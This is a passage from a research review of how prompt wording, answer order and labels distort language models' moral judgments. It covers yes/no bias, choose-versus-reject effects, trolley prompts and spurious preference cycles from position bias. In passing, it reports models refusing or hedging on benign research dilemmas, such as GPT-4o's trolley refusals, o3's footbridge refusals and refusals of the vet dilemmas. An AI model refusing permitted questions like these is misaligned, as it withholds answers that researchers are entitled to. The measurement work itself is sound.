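Llama 3 8B's answers were much more consistent when the options were swapped than when the question was negated, so something other than a constant position bias must have changed its answers. Llama 2 13B was more consistent under negation than under swapping, which could happen if negating the question changed its position bias. All three models had few cycles, even though two of them answered the original and negated questions consistently less often than chance.

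Asking the models to reason first didn't reliably help. It raised Phi-3-mini's negation score on documents from 39.4 to 80.5 percent but lowered Llama 2 13B's score on summaries from 84.0 to 40.3 percent. These models are old and mostly small, and Lehmann and colleagues' results suggest that larger ones may have less trouble with opposite words. Neither experiment tested moral comparisons.

### Less wrong does not always mean better

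A model can understand both questions and still have good reason to answer them differently. Many people would say that donating a kidney to a stranger is better than donating blood, but neither act is more wrong, because neither is wrong. A forced choice requires an answer to "which is more wrong?" anyway, and recoding would count that arbitrary answer as a moral preference.

One way to describe this is to give every act a moral value, with zero as the boundary of what is permissible. An act is better than another if its value is higher, but it is more wrong only if it falls further below zero, so all permissible acts tie on wrongness. On this account, the two questions have opposite answers only when at least one act is wrong.

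Another problem arises when both acts are wrong. A model may rate the betrayal as less wrong than the desecration and still reject both. The recoded answer correctly ranks the betrayal as less wrong, but it doesn't show that the model would recommend the betrayal. If the question is "Which should the person do?", the model's answer may be "neither", which a forced choice doesn't allow.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested how much changing the moral word in a question affects a model's judgment and how much it affects only the way the model answers. The study covered eight recent models in six languages, using up to 105 short stories about single acts. Every question was asked with each of two opposite terms, for instance whether what a character did was wrong and whether it was right. The models answered in several formats, including a free sentence and a letter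 that stood for a full statement.

Huang and colleagues converted all answers to the same scale. Suppose a model judges an act wrong in 90 percent of its answers when the question contains "wrong" and in 70 percent when it contains "right". The average, 80 percent, is its judgment, and half the difference, 10 points, is the effect of the wording. The same calculation separates d from p, but with log-odds instead of probabilities.

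Changing the named term moved the score by at least half of its full range in 27 percent of cases when the models answered with letters, and in 8 percent when they answered in free sentences. With letters, models tended to choose the statement containing the word used in the question. This tendency averaged +0.08 and was positive in all 48 combinations of model and language. It ranged from +0.02 for GPT-6.1 sol and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to +0.20 for Mistral Medium 3.5. Swapping the order of the statements doesn't remove it.

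The difference between 27 and 8 percent suggests that much of the wording effect comes from the answer format rather than a changed judgment. Some of the difference may also arise because Huang and colleagues excluded replies that took no side. Only 85 percent of free-sentence answers took a side, compared with 99 percent of letter answers. The letter format therefore made models choose in some cases where they would have hedged in a free sentence, and wording may matter most in those cases.

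The choice of moral words also affected the results. When the researchers replaced one pair of opposites with another, such as wrong and right with oppose and support, the letter scores across stories had a median correlation of 0.82 with the original scores. The correlation was 0.72 when they kept the words and changed the model, so changing the words altered the results somewhat less than changing the model did. However, these questions were all about one act at a time, such as "Was this wrong?", rather than comparisons such as "Which of these is worse?"

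### Choosing and rejecting in people

Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, studied a similar problem in people. Participants saw pairs in which one option, called "enriched", had more good features and more bad features than the other, called "impoverished". Some participants had to choose an option and others had to reject one. If people reject the option they would not choose, the share who choose an option and the share who reject it should add up to 100 percent.

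Shafir predicted that they wouldn't. He argued that people give good features extra weight when choosing, because they are looking for reasons to choose, and give bad features extra weight when rejecting, because they are looking for reasons to reject. The enriched option has more good and more bad features than the plainer one. In *Choosing versus rejecting*, participants tended to choose the enriched option more often than the plainer one, and also to reject it more often.

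Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. The open-science group FORRT lists two failures in its record *Choosing versus rejecting*. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a large replication project, found a small effect in the opposite direction. In 2021, Chandrashekar and colleagues closely repeated the original study with 1,026 participants and found no consistent support for it.

Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the original descriptions were out of date. A feature that seemed attractive in 1993 may no longer seem so, in which case the option is no longer enriched as intended. They updated the features and reproduced the original findings. They also warned that a word-for-word replication can mislead if the words have changed in meaning or appeal. This is a fair defence, but it makes the theory harder to test, because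 researchers have to establish which features are attractive before running the experiment.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* compares the 1993 and 2021 results and favours accentuation, the idea that people give the differences between options more weight when choosing than when rejecting.

The two explanations affect a ranking differently. Accentuation can make the shares for choosing and rejecting an option add up to more or less than 100 percent, but the same option is always preferred under both questions. Suppose the enriched option is ahead by a gap of 1 when people choose and 0.5 when they reject. They then choose it 73 percent of the time and reject it 38 percent of the time, for a total of 111 percent. If it is behind by the same amounts, the shares are 27 and 62 percent, for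 a total of 89 percent. Extra weight for good and bad features can change which option is preferred, because people may both choose and reject the same option more often than the other.

### A vivid option can rank both best and worst

Shafir's explanation leads to a simple model of moral comparisons. Each act has a moral value and a vividness, which makes the act more likely to be chosen whichever question is asked. The act chosen as better is the one with the higher value plus vividness. The act chosen as worse is the one with the higher vividness minus value, so if the other act is then recorded as better, the resulting ranking follows value minus vividness.

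In an invented example, a clerk returns a lost umbrella, a nurse breaks into a pharmacy to get medicine for a dying patient, and a neighbour tells a white lie. There is much to say both for and against the break-in, so it gets a high vividness.

| Act | Value | Vividness | Score under "better" | Recoded score under "worse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning the umbrella | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
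| Breaking into the pharmacy | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| Telling a white lie | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The model ranks the break-in best, the umbrella second and the lie last when asked which option is better. When asked which is worse, it ranks the umbrella best, the lie second and the break-in last. Between the break-in and the umbrella, it picks the break-in as better 65 percent of the time and as worse 77 percent of the time.

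Both rankings are perfectly transitive, because each follows a single score per act. Neither question alone would ever show a cycle beyond sampling noise, and yet the rankings disagree about the break-in in both of its pairs. In general, the two questions disagree about a pair whenever the acts differ more in vividness than in value. (Combining answers from both questions in one ranking can also create cycles.)

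Shafir's weighting of good and bad features produces this model exactly. Let g be the total weight of an option's good features, b the total weight of its bad ones, and w the extra weight that a question gives to the features that fit it. The scores are then:

- choosing: (1 + w)g − b
- rejecting, after recoding: g − (1 + w)b

Their average is (1 + w/2)(g − b), which is the option's net value scaled up slightly. Half their difference is (w/2)(g + b), so vividness is proportional to the sum of the option's good and bad points. If both questions add the same extra weight, averaging them removes vividness and keeps the order of the net values.

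Vividness could also explain part of the gap between "larger" and "smaller" questions, though Lehmann and colleagues provide some evidence that this isn't the main effect of fame. Famous cities tend to be large, so a model that favored famous names would do well when asked for the larger city and badly when asked for the smaller one. In a subset where the more famous item was the larger one half the time, models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when fame and size agreed. Simply favoring famous names would help on one question and hurt on the other, so the effect would largely cancel across the two. The models seem instead to have used fame as a sign of size. Whether vivid moral acts attract answers as proposed remains untested.

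### Whom to save and whom to sacrifice

Moral tests of language models differ in whether they ask for the better or the worse option, sometimes when the dilemmas are nearly the same. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, presented 640 dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine and asked whom the car should save. Chawla and colleagues asked whom to sacrifice and recorded the person chosen as the winner of each comparison, so a high score means less protection.

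Recoding can mislead even when there are only two people and saving one means sacrificing the other. A model biased toward the first option would tend to save the first person in one study and sacrifice the first person in the other. Chawla and colleagues used both orders, which spreads this bias evenly over the people they compared. It doesn't correct for a bias toward a particular person, such as someone whose description stands out, who could be chosen more often both to be saved and to be sacrificed.

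A model may also give different reasons when asked "Who should be sacrificed?", which requires it to name a victim, than when asked "Whom should the car save?", which invites reasons for protecting someone. Samway and colleagues built their list of 16 kinds of moral reason by reading about 100 answers, and several are explicitly reasons for saving, such as "Save the Vulnerable". They also found that models gave more duty-based reasons when they reasoned before deciding and more outcome-based reasons when they explained a decision afterwards. If that order affects which reasons a model gives, changing "save" to "sacrifice" could plausibly do so too. Comparing the two studies can't settle this because they used different prompts and largely different models.

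Few studies, and possibly none, directly test whether asking which option is "worse" instead of "better" changes a model's moral comparisons. Moral benchmarks usually use only one of the two wordings. *MoralBench* (2024) asks models to select the more moral of two statements. *Right vs. Right* (2024) asks which of two actions the model recommends, repeats the question with the actions swapped, and also asks whether the model recommends Action A rather than Action B. It varies the order and the answer format but never asks which action is worse.

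A direct test would need only four prompts per pair, asking the "save" and "sacrifice" questions with the options in both orders. Let d be the preference for saving X over Y, v the added tendency to choose X under either question, and p the tendency to choose the option listed first.

| Question | First line | Log-odds of protecting X, after recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Save | X | d + v + p |
| Save | Y | d + v − p |
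| Sacrifice | X | d − v − p |
| Sacrifice | Y | d − v + p |

The average of all four is d, and half the difference between the "save" average and the "sacrifice" average is v. With only one order, a researcher could recover d and the sum v + p, but couldn't tell an attraction to X from an attraction to the first line.

A nonzero v could come from vividness, a real difference in meaning between the questions, or difficulty with the word "sacrifice". Results from many pairs would help to separate these causes. If "sacrifice" is harder to process, preferences should be weaker under that question for all pairs, but the model should still favor the same person in each pair. If vividness is responsible, the same people should attract extra answers under both questions, whomever they are paired with, and adding morally irrelevant detail to a description should increase the effect. If neither pattern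 appears, a difference in meaning becomes more likely, and averaging the two questions would then combine two moral judgments that researchers should report separately.

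## What moves a yes-or-no moral verdict

Many moral tests ask about one act at a time and accept only "yes" or "no". When a researcher reverses the question, a consistent model should reverse its answer. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models often answer "no" to both versions, which people tend not to do.

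*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 answered the same 22 problems as 285 people from a representative US sample. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

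Because "no" often means doing nothing, a bias toward inaction could look like a bias toward "no". Reversing the question separates the two. A model biased toward inaction should answer "no" to "Should the doctor help the patient die?" and "yes" to "Should the doctor refuse?" The models favored both "no" and inaction. Both biases also appeared in a second study, which compared logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas, and in a third, which used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

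In the fourth study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both tendencies, but the version without chatbot training didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training causes both tendencies, at least in Llama 3.1.

The effect can be large in newer models. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, reversed questions in the same way and measured how much more often models answered "no" to both versions than "yes" to both. With reasoning turned off, the difference was 86 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 33 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

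### Approve or oppose, yes first or no first

These figures don't show why a model says "no". If a prompt ends with "answer yes or no", "no" is a negative verdict, a particular word and the last option printed. A bias toward any of these three would produce the same answers.

To separate them, Huang gave ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 20 dilemmas, 19 of them word for word from Cheung and colleagues. In each dilemma, an act with better overall consequences conflicts with a moral rule. Huang ran the models with different amounts of reasoning, which made 23 configurations and took 1,353,104 separate calls. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

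The test has four core prompts. Each asks the model either whether it approves of the act or whether it opposes it, and gives the answers as either "yes or no" or "no or yes". Huang repeated these four prompts in 12 wordings. The table shows invented results for one dilemma, in which a doctor considers helping a dying patient end his life. A "no" to the "oppose" question counts as favouring the act.

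| Question | Answers printed as | Probability of "yes" | Probability of favouring the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes or no | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Do you oppose? | yes or no | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Do you approve? | no or yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Do you oppose? | no or yes | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Let p₊ be the probability of favouring the act when "yes" favours it, and p₋ the probability when "no" favours it. The model's stance, z, and its bias, b, are then:

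z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

A z of 1 means the model always favours the act, and −1 means it never does. A b of 1 means it always answers "yes", and −1 means it always answers "no".

With "yes or no", z is 0.30 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.20 and b is 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60. With "no or yes", z is again 0.20, but b is only −0.20. The average of the two biases, −0.40, is the pull toward the word "no". Half their difference, −0.20, is the pull toward the last option. The two pulls add up in the usual order, where "no" comes last, and partly cancel in the other order.

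This imaginary model slightly favours helping the patient. A researcher who asked only "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" would see it approve 30 percent of the time and conclude that it opposed helping.

Averaged over the dilemmas, Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 in the usual order, with "no" last, so it answered "no" to almost everything. A bias toward the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a bias toward the last option accounted for −0.21. Printing "no" first would reverse the sign of the position effect, leaving a total bias of about −0.49.

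### Letters in place of yes and no

The pull of −0.70 could still come from either the word "no" or a tendency to give negative verdicts, because "no" is the negative verdict in all four prompts. Huang therefore replaced the words with letters. A prompt might ask whether the model approves and tell it to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. The prompts vary the verb, which letter means yes, and whether the negative answer is printed first, giving eight combinations.

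Across the eight versions of the question, each letter and each position stands for "yes" equally often, so a pull toward A or toward the first option can't make "yes" more common overall. A moral opinion can't either, since a model that says yes to "approve" should say no to "oppose". Any difference between the shares of "yes" and "no" answers is therefore verdict attachment. The table gives the averages for three models without reasoning. A negative position score means a pull toward the last option.

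| Model | Bias with "yes or no" | Pull of the word | Pull of position | Verdict attachment with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

When letters replaced "yes" and "no" as the answer labels, Sonnet 4.5 stopped leaning toward the negative verdict and instead leaned toward one of the letters, by 0.40. Its many "no" answers therefore mostly reflected a preference for the word rather than disapproval.

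Luna looked nearly unbiased when answering "yes or no", but it gave the affirmative answer 71 percent of the time when the answers were labeled with letters. The published averages imply that it said it approved of the act in about 57 percent of cases and opposed it in about 85 percent. For a consistent model, the two figures would add up to 100 percent.

Reversing the verb and the answer order can't separate a pull toward the word "yes" from a pull toward the affirmative verdict, because "yes" carries that verdict in every such prompt. The design measures only the sum of the two pulls, which for Luna was −0.03. If Luna's verdict attachment of +0.42 also operates when it answers in words, the words themselves must contribute about −0.45, a pull toward "no" that cancels it. Alternatively, translating verdicts into letters may create the affirmative lean.

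The letters A and B alone don't cause verdict attachment. Luna's attachment was positive in all 15 tests, which varied the labels and the amount of reasoning, and ranged from +0.16 to +0.42. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4-mini also had attachments between +0.12 and +0.32 with A and B. An earlier version of Huang's paper, which covered fewer models, found verdict attachment of about zero in every frontier model.

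One possible explanation is that these models repeat the moral word in the question, saying they approve when asked about approving and that they oppose when asked about opposing. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* found a tendency of this kind when models answered with letters.

### When approve and oppose are not opposites

A person with no view on an act could honestly say "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Some of the apparent bias toward "no" might therefore be neutrality.

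The letter prompts count against neutrality as the explanation for Sonnet 4.5, because a neutral model should also choose the letter that stands for "no". Sonnet 4.5 gave complete sets of usable answers for only 11 of the 18 dilemmas with A and B. It did so for all 18 with 1 and 2, where the verdict attachment was −0.13. Neutrality could explain an attachment of that size, but not most of the −0.70.

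Huang also tried reversing the question as Cheung and colleagues did, by naming the alternative act instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". In the usual answer order, Sonnet 4.5's bias changed from −0.91 to −0.96 and Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.94.

Luna changed more. Its verdict attachment with A and B fell from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, while its pull toward the word "no" grew from −0.03 to −0.29. The large attachment therefore comes from how Luna handles "approve" and "oppose", and a researcher who used other questions might not find it.

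### Why the bias shows mainly near ties

To locate the bias, Huang measured each model's moral view without using yes-or-no answers. The models rated how acceptable each act was, on scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The rating questions also varied in wording, in which end of the scale meant "acceptable", and in whether they named the act or its alternative. The combined ratings give a score θ from −1 (fully against the act) to 1 (fully in favour). Changing the form of the rating question typically moved θ by only 0.10 to 0.21.

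Huang then fitted a logistic function to the yes-or-no answers:

p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s))

The first parameter, m, is susceptibility, which measures how far the form of the question shifts the verdict along the model's own moral scale. The second, s, is decisiveness. A model with a smaller s is more decisive, meaning its answers switch more sharply from one verdict to the other around θ = 0. In the log-odds terms used for order and labels, the preference gap is θ/s and the pull is m/s.

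The next table shows the effect of a susceptibility of −0.3, which is a pull toward "no".

| θ | s | p₊ | p₋ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

As with order and labels, a pull of the same size changes many answers only when the model is close to evenly split between them. A decisive model can therefore show a large bias on close dilemmas and almost none on clear ones. Every call used the same randomness setting for sampling, yet s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, so that setting alone doesn't explain decisiveness.

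A small average bias can therefore have different causes. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so any pull should have been easy to see, yet its fitted susceptibility to the answer word was only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three. In its fit, the small average comes from two sizeable pulls in opposite directions, one toward "no" and one toward the first option. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that its susceptibility is hard to estimate.

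Huang's description of the GPT-5.4-mini result as genuine robustness holds only for the word and position pulls. The same configuration had a verdict attachment of +0.22 with letters. The interval around its word susceptibility, from −0.12 to +0.09, is also consistent with a modest pull.

If susceptibility and decisiveness describe the model rather than the dilemmas, they should predict the model's bias on new dilemmas. Huang tested this on Haiku 4.5 with ten new dilemmas, and recorded the predictions before decoding any yes-or-no answers. The predicted word pull was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. For position, the predicted value was −0.37 and the observed one was −0.32.

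The averages were close, but the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word pull and 0.39 for the position pull. Reusing the average position pull from the original dilemmas would have worked better than the fitted model. The two parameters help explain why a bias disappears on clear cases, but this test gives little reason to trust them for a particular dilemma.

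It remains uncertain how well the results apply to other dilemmas, despite the large number of calls. Huang calculated the nominal 95 percent intervals by resampling at most 18 dilemmas, and simulations suggested that these intervals contained the true value about 90 percent of the time. The dilemmas are also familiar and may have been in the models' training data.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning reduced the largest biases. It moved the bias in the usual answer order toward zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5.

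Reasoning didn't reduce every pull, though. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02 but didn't clearly change the word pull. Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, so changes in the service may have contributed. GPT-5.4-mini's bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort.

As reasoning increased, Luna's bias in the usual "yes or no" order hardly changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. Testing only the "yes or no" prompts would have missed this effect of reasoning.

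Asking a model to reason also doesn't guarantee that it will. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5 percent of calls. When Huang allowed it up to 8,000, it typically used seven. In a comparison between "reasoning" and "no reasoning", both sets of answers may therefore have involved almost no reasoning.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang also removed the answer words and labels, instructing the model to choose a single course of action and state it in its own words, without using yes, no or a letter. Judge models from two families then recorded which course it had chosen.

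Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5 percent of 23,035 responses. They agreed on 99.3 percent of the responses that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the model had made a clear choice, never about which choice it had made. When Huang checked 120 difficult cases by hand, this question was again the main source of disagreement.

Free-sentence answers took a side less often in *Same Judgment, Different Yes* than in Huang's study, probably in part because Huang's prompts told models to choose one course of action. Free-text prompts can therefore still force a choice on a model that would otherwise hedge.

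The agreement between judges shows that they can read the answers reliably, but the answers themselves could still be biased. The correlation between free-text choices and numerical ratings, which had a median of 0.87 across configurations, is better evidence against bias. However, correlation depends on how the dilemmas compare with each other, so it would not reveal a bias that shifted every free-text answer by the same amount.

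### Trolley problems with "No or Yes"

In the trolley problem, someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, saving the five requires pushing someone to their death. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that an OpenAI reasoning model gave utilitarian answers, those that save the greater number, more often than GPT-4o did. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with four older OpenAI models and several prompts.

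In the original prompt, the question is "Should I pull the lever?" and the answer must be "Yes or No". One variant reverses the options to "No or Yes", and another changes the question to whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. Each percentage below comes from 100 answers to the trolley problem.

| Model | "Yes" to original prompt | "Yes" with "No or Yes" | "Yes" to "morally permissible" |
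|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 |

Reversing the answer words made little difference compared with changing the question. Of GPT-4o's answers, 69 percent were refusals or took no clear side, so its 14 percent doesn't mean that it usually said "no". Himmelreich attributes the refusals and unclear answers to safety training triggered by requests for advice. "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" can also have different answers, since an act may be permissible without being what someone should do. But GPT-4o also said "yes" every time when the prompt kept "Should I?" and described the scenario in full.

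An answer habit can easily be mistaken for a moral view. For example, GPT-4o-mini kept saying "yes" to the trolley problem even when the prompt reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". But it almost always said "no" to "Should I?" questions about the footbridge, so it wasn't saying "yes" to everything.

In the footbridge problem, answer order affected whether the reasoning models answered at all. When the prompt offered "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", o3's refusals fell from 55 to 28 percent and its "no" answers rose from 40 to 66 percent, while its "yes" answers stayed at about 5 percent. The same happened with o3-mini, whose refusals fell from 86 to 52 percent. Counting only "yes" answers would have hidden the effect of order in both models.

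GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to the original trolley prompt also changed over time, falling from 30 to 14 percent in nine days although the version number stayed the same. Researchers who compare two forms of a question should therefore run them at the same time.

### A lean toward "no" or toward agreement

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for this tendency with questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. One version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Others asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

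Braun concluded that in English the models lean toward the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. This would fit the findings of Cheung and colleagues, but the published English counts only partly support that conclusion. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to the "agree" question 38 percent of the time and to the "disagree" question 92 percent of the time. Consistent answers would add up to 100 percent. These add up to 130 percent, so b is +0.30, a lean toward "yes". The same calculation gives +0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B, +0.28 for Gemma, +0.20 for Mistral and −0.02 for GPT-4o.

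Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing how often each model answered "no" with how often it had chosen the second option in the two-option version. That comparison works for the "agree" question, where "no" stands for the second option. In the "disagree" question, "no" stands for the first option, which the models had chosen more often. All five models said "no" to that question less often than they had chosen the first option.

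All five models did become less likely to give the answer that matched the first option when the two-option question was changed to a plain yes-or-no question, so that part of the result holds. A bias toward "no" could cause this, but so could a bias toward the first option in the two-option version, where Braun never changed the order of the options.

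## How a pull without moral content becomes a cycle

The simplest way to see how a position or label bias creates a cycle is to give an imaginary model one fixed value for each act, plus the same pull toward whichever act comes first. The log-odds of picking the first-listed act are then

value of the first act − value of the second act + b

where b is the pull, including any pull toward the letter A if A always labels the first line.

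Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, credits this formula to Davidson and Beaver, who in 1977 extended the Bradley–Terry model to cover advantages such as playing white in chess. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives an equivalent form, in which going first multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. A pull of 0.6, for example, multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply the formula to 21 language models that judged chatbot answers, with a separate b for each model.

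The calculations below use invented values. They also assume that the researcher knows the majority direction in every pair exactly, with no sampling error.

### One set of values, two lists

Suppose acts X, Y and Z have values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and the pull is 0.6. A researcher lists the three acts and prints each pair in list order. The table shows which act the model usually picks and how often.

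| Pair | List X, Y, Z | List Z, Y, X |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X (0.731) | Y (0.550) |
| Y and Z | Y (0.750) | Z (0.525) |
| X and Z | X (0.818) | X (0.574) |

With the list X, Y, Z, the pull and the values favour the same act in every pair, so the choices give the right ranking. With the list Z, Y, X, they favour different acts in every pair. The pull of 0.6 outweighs the gap of 0.5 between Y and Z and the gap of 0.4 between X and Y, but not the gap of 0.9 between X and Z. The model therefore picks Z over Y, Y over X, and X over Z, which is a cycle even though the model's values never changed.

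Holding the order fixed, as Chawla and colleagues did in one check, doesn't prevent this, since the second list is itself a fixed order.

Sampling only one answer per pair would make the two lists harder to tell apart. The three answers would form a cycle about 15 percent of the time with the first list and 26 percent with the second, whereas first-token probabilities would show the cycle every time.

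A stronger pull doesn't always produce more cycles. Here is what happens with the list Z, Y, X as the pull grows:

| Pull | Z or Y | Y or X | Z or X | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Y | X | X | ranking X, Y, Z |
| 0.45 | Y | Y | X | ranking Y, X, Z |
| 0.6 | Z | Y | X | cycle |
| 1.2 | Z | Y | Z | ranking Z, Y, X |

The cycle appears only when the pull is between 0.5 and 0.9. Above 0.9, the answers are transitive again, but the ranking is reversed. A researcher who measured only transitivity would think the model had become more consistent, even though its bias had grown.

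### When a pull can create a cycle

The neighbouring gaps are those between X and Y and between Y and Z. The wide gap, between X and Z, is their sum. A pull can reverse the model's choice in a pair only if it is larger than that pair's gap. Otherwise the model chooses the act with the higher value in either order.

Three acts can form only two cycles:

- Z over Y, Y over X, X over Z. The first two choices go against the values, so the pull must be larger than both neighbouring gaps.
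- X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X. The last choice goes against the values, so the pull must be larger than the wide gap, and therefore larger than both neighbouring gaps too.

A triple of options can form a spurious cycle only if both gaps between neighbouring options are smaller than the pull.

How often these vulnerable triples form a cycle depends on how the researcher orders the acts in each pair. Suppose a coin flip decides which act comes first. If the wide gap is larger than the pull, X always beats Z, and a cycle appears when Y comes before X and Z comes before Y, which happens a quarter of the time. If the wide gap is also smaller than the pull, the first act wins every pair. Two of the eight possible arrangements are then cycles, so the rate is again a quarter, the same as if a coin flip decided each answer.

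Drawing one random list for all three acts gives fewer cycles. If the wide gap is larger than the pull, only one of the six possible lists (Z, Y, X) produces a cycle. If the gap is smaller, none does.

The difference grows with the number of acts. Suppose seven acts are spaced 0.3 apart and the pull is 0.7. The pull then determines the choice in every pair that is one or two steps apart, and the values determine the rest. Of the 35 triples, 16 are vulnerable.

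- With a separate coin flip for each pair, 4 triples are cyclic on average.
- With one list from best to worst, none are.
- With one list from worst to best, 11 are.

A model that answered at random would average 8.75 cycles. A model with a perfect ranking can therefore look less consistent than that, just because the researcher listed the acts in the wrong direction.

The worst arrangement for a single triple is a rotation, in which each act comes first once. As written, the cycle measure in *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing models' values by having them judge one another's responses, uses this arrangement, comparing response 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1. A judge that always picked whichever response came first would be cyclic in every such triple. It would also score 100 percent on the separate measure of order bias, so the two measures partly capture the same thing.

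*EigenBench* tested five models and found a strong pull toward the last response in Claude 3 Haiku and toward the first in GPT-4.1 Nano. A more structured procedure for collecting judgments reduced almost every measure of inconsistency. This is consistent with order bias causing many of the cycles, though the procedure could also have reduced order bias and cycles separately.

### What the strength of a cycle reveals

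In the cycle from the list Z, Y, X, the log-odds of the three winning choices are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They add up to 0.6, which is exactly the pull. The gaps between the values sum to zero around a full loop, so only the pull remains. It is added when the winner came first and subtracted when the winner came second. Here two winners came first and one came second, so the total is one pull.

This limits how strong a spurious cycle can look. If a single list produces the cycle, the log-odds of the weakest of the three choices can be at most a third of the pull. With a pull of 0.6, that is 0.2, or a probability of 0.55. For all three choices to reach 0.75, the pull would have to be about 3.3, and a model with that pull would pick the first of two equally good acts 96 percent of the time, which would be hard to miss. In a rotation, the three log-odds add up to three pulls instead of one, so the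 same bias can produce a much stronger-looking cycle.

A researcher can also estimate the pull from the total around a loop, without swapping the acts. Cai and colleagues prove that the pull can be separated from the values exactly when the comparisons connect all the options and the positive and negative counts don't cancel around at least one loop. They can't cancel around a loop of three, because three is odd. Given exact probabilities for the list Z, Y, X, a researcher could therefore recover the pull of 0.6 and all the gaps between the values.

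But this works only if the model has one value per act. A model with no position bias and a genuine cyclic preference, with log-odds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, would give the same three probabilities, so data from one list can't distinguish the two models.

Some designs make a pull toward the first option impossible to detect. Suppose a researcher only ever compares an injury with a betrayal and always prints the injury first. Every loop then has an even number of pairs. Going around the loop, the pull is added in half of the pairs and subtracted in the other half, so it cancels out and creates no cycles. A pull of 0.6 would produce the same answers as an extra 0.6 in the value of every injury.

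Including b in the analysis matters in practice when most pairs appear in only one order. Cai and colleagues tested this with five order-sensitive judges on three collections of chatbot answers, which humans had rated for quality rather than on moral grounds. They left only 5 percent of the comparisons in the swapped order. A pooled ranking that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human choices, while their method, which estimates b, stayed stable.

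### How constant the pull is

If the formula is right, swapping two options should change the verdict mainly when their values are close. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) showed six small models pairs of texts from a set of 200 school texts, in both orders, and had them judge which text was easier to understand. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders for 66 percent of the pairs that teachers' ratings placed closest together, and for 96 percent of the pairs the ratings placed furthest apart.

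Random noise would also affect close pairs most, so this pattern alone doesn't establish a pull. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence. Noise should favour each position about equally, but when GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed with the order, the model favoured whichever text came first in 97 percent of cases. For the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, the figure was 61 percent, so noise probably explains more of its changes.

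However, a model's pull can change from one task to another. GPT-5.4-mini's pull reversed direction on a second task, grading student essays, where it favoured the first essay in only 3 percent of its inconsistent pairs. A researcher therefore can't measure b on one kind of question and assume it applies to another.

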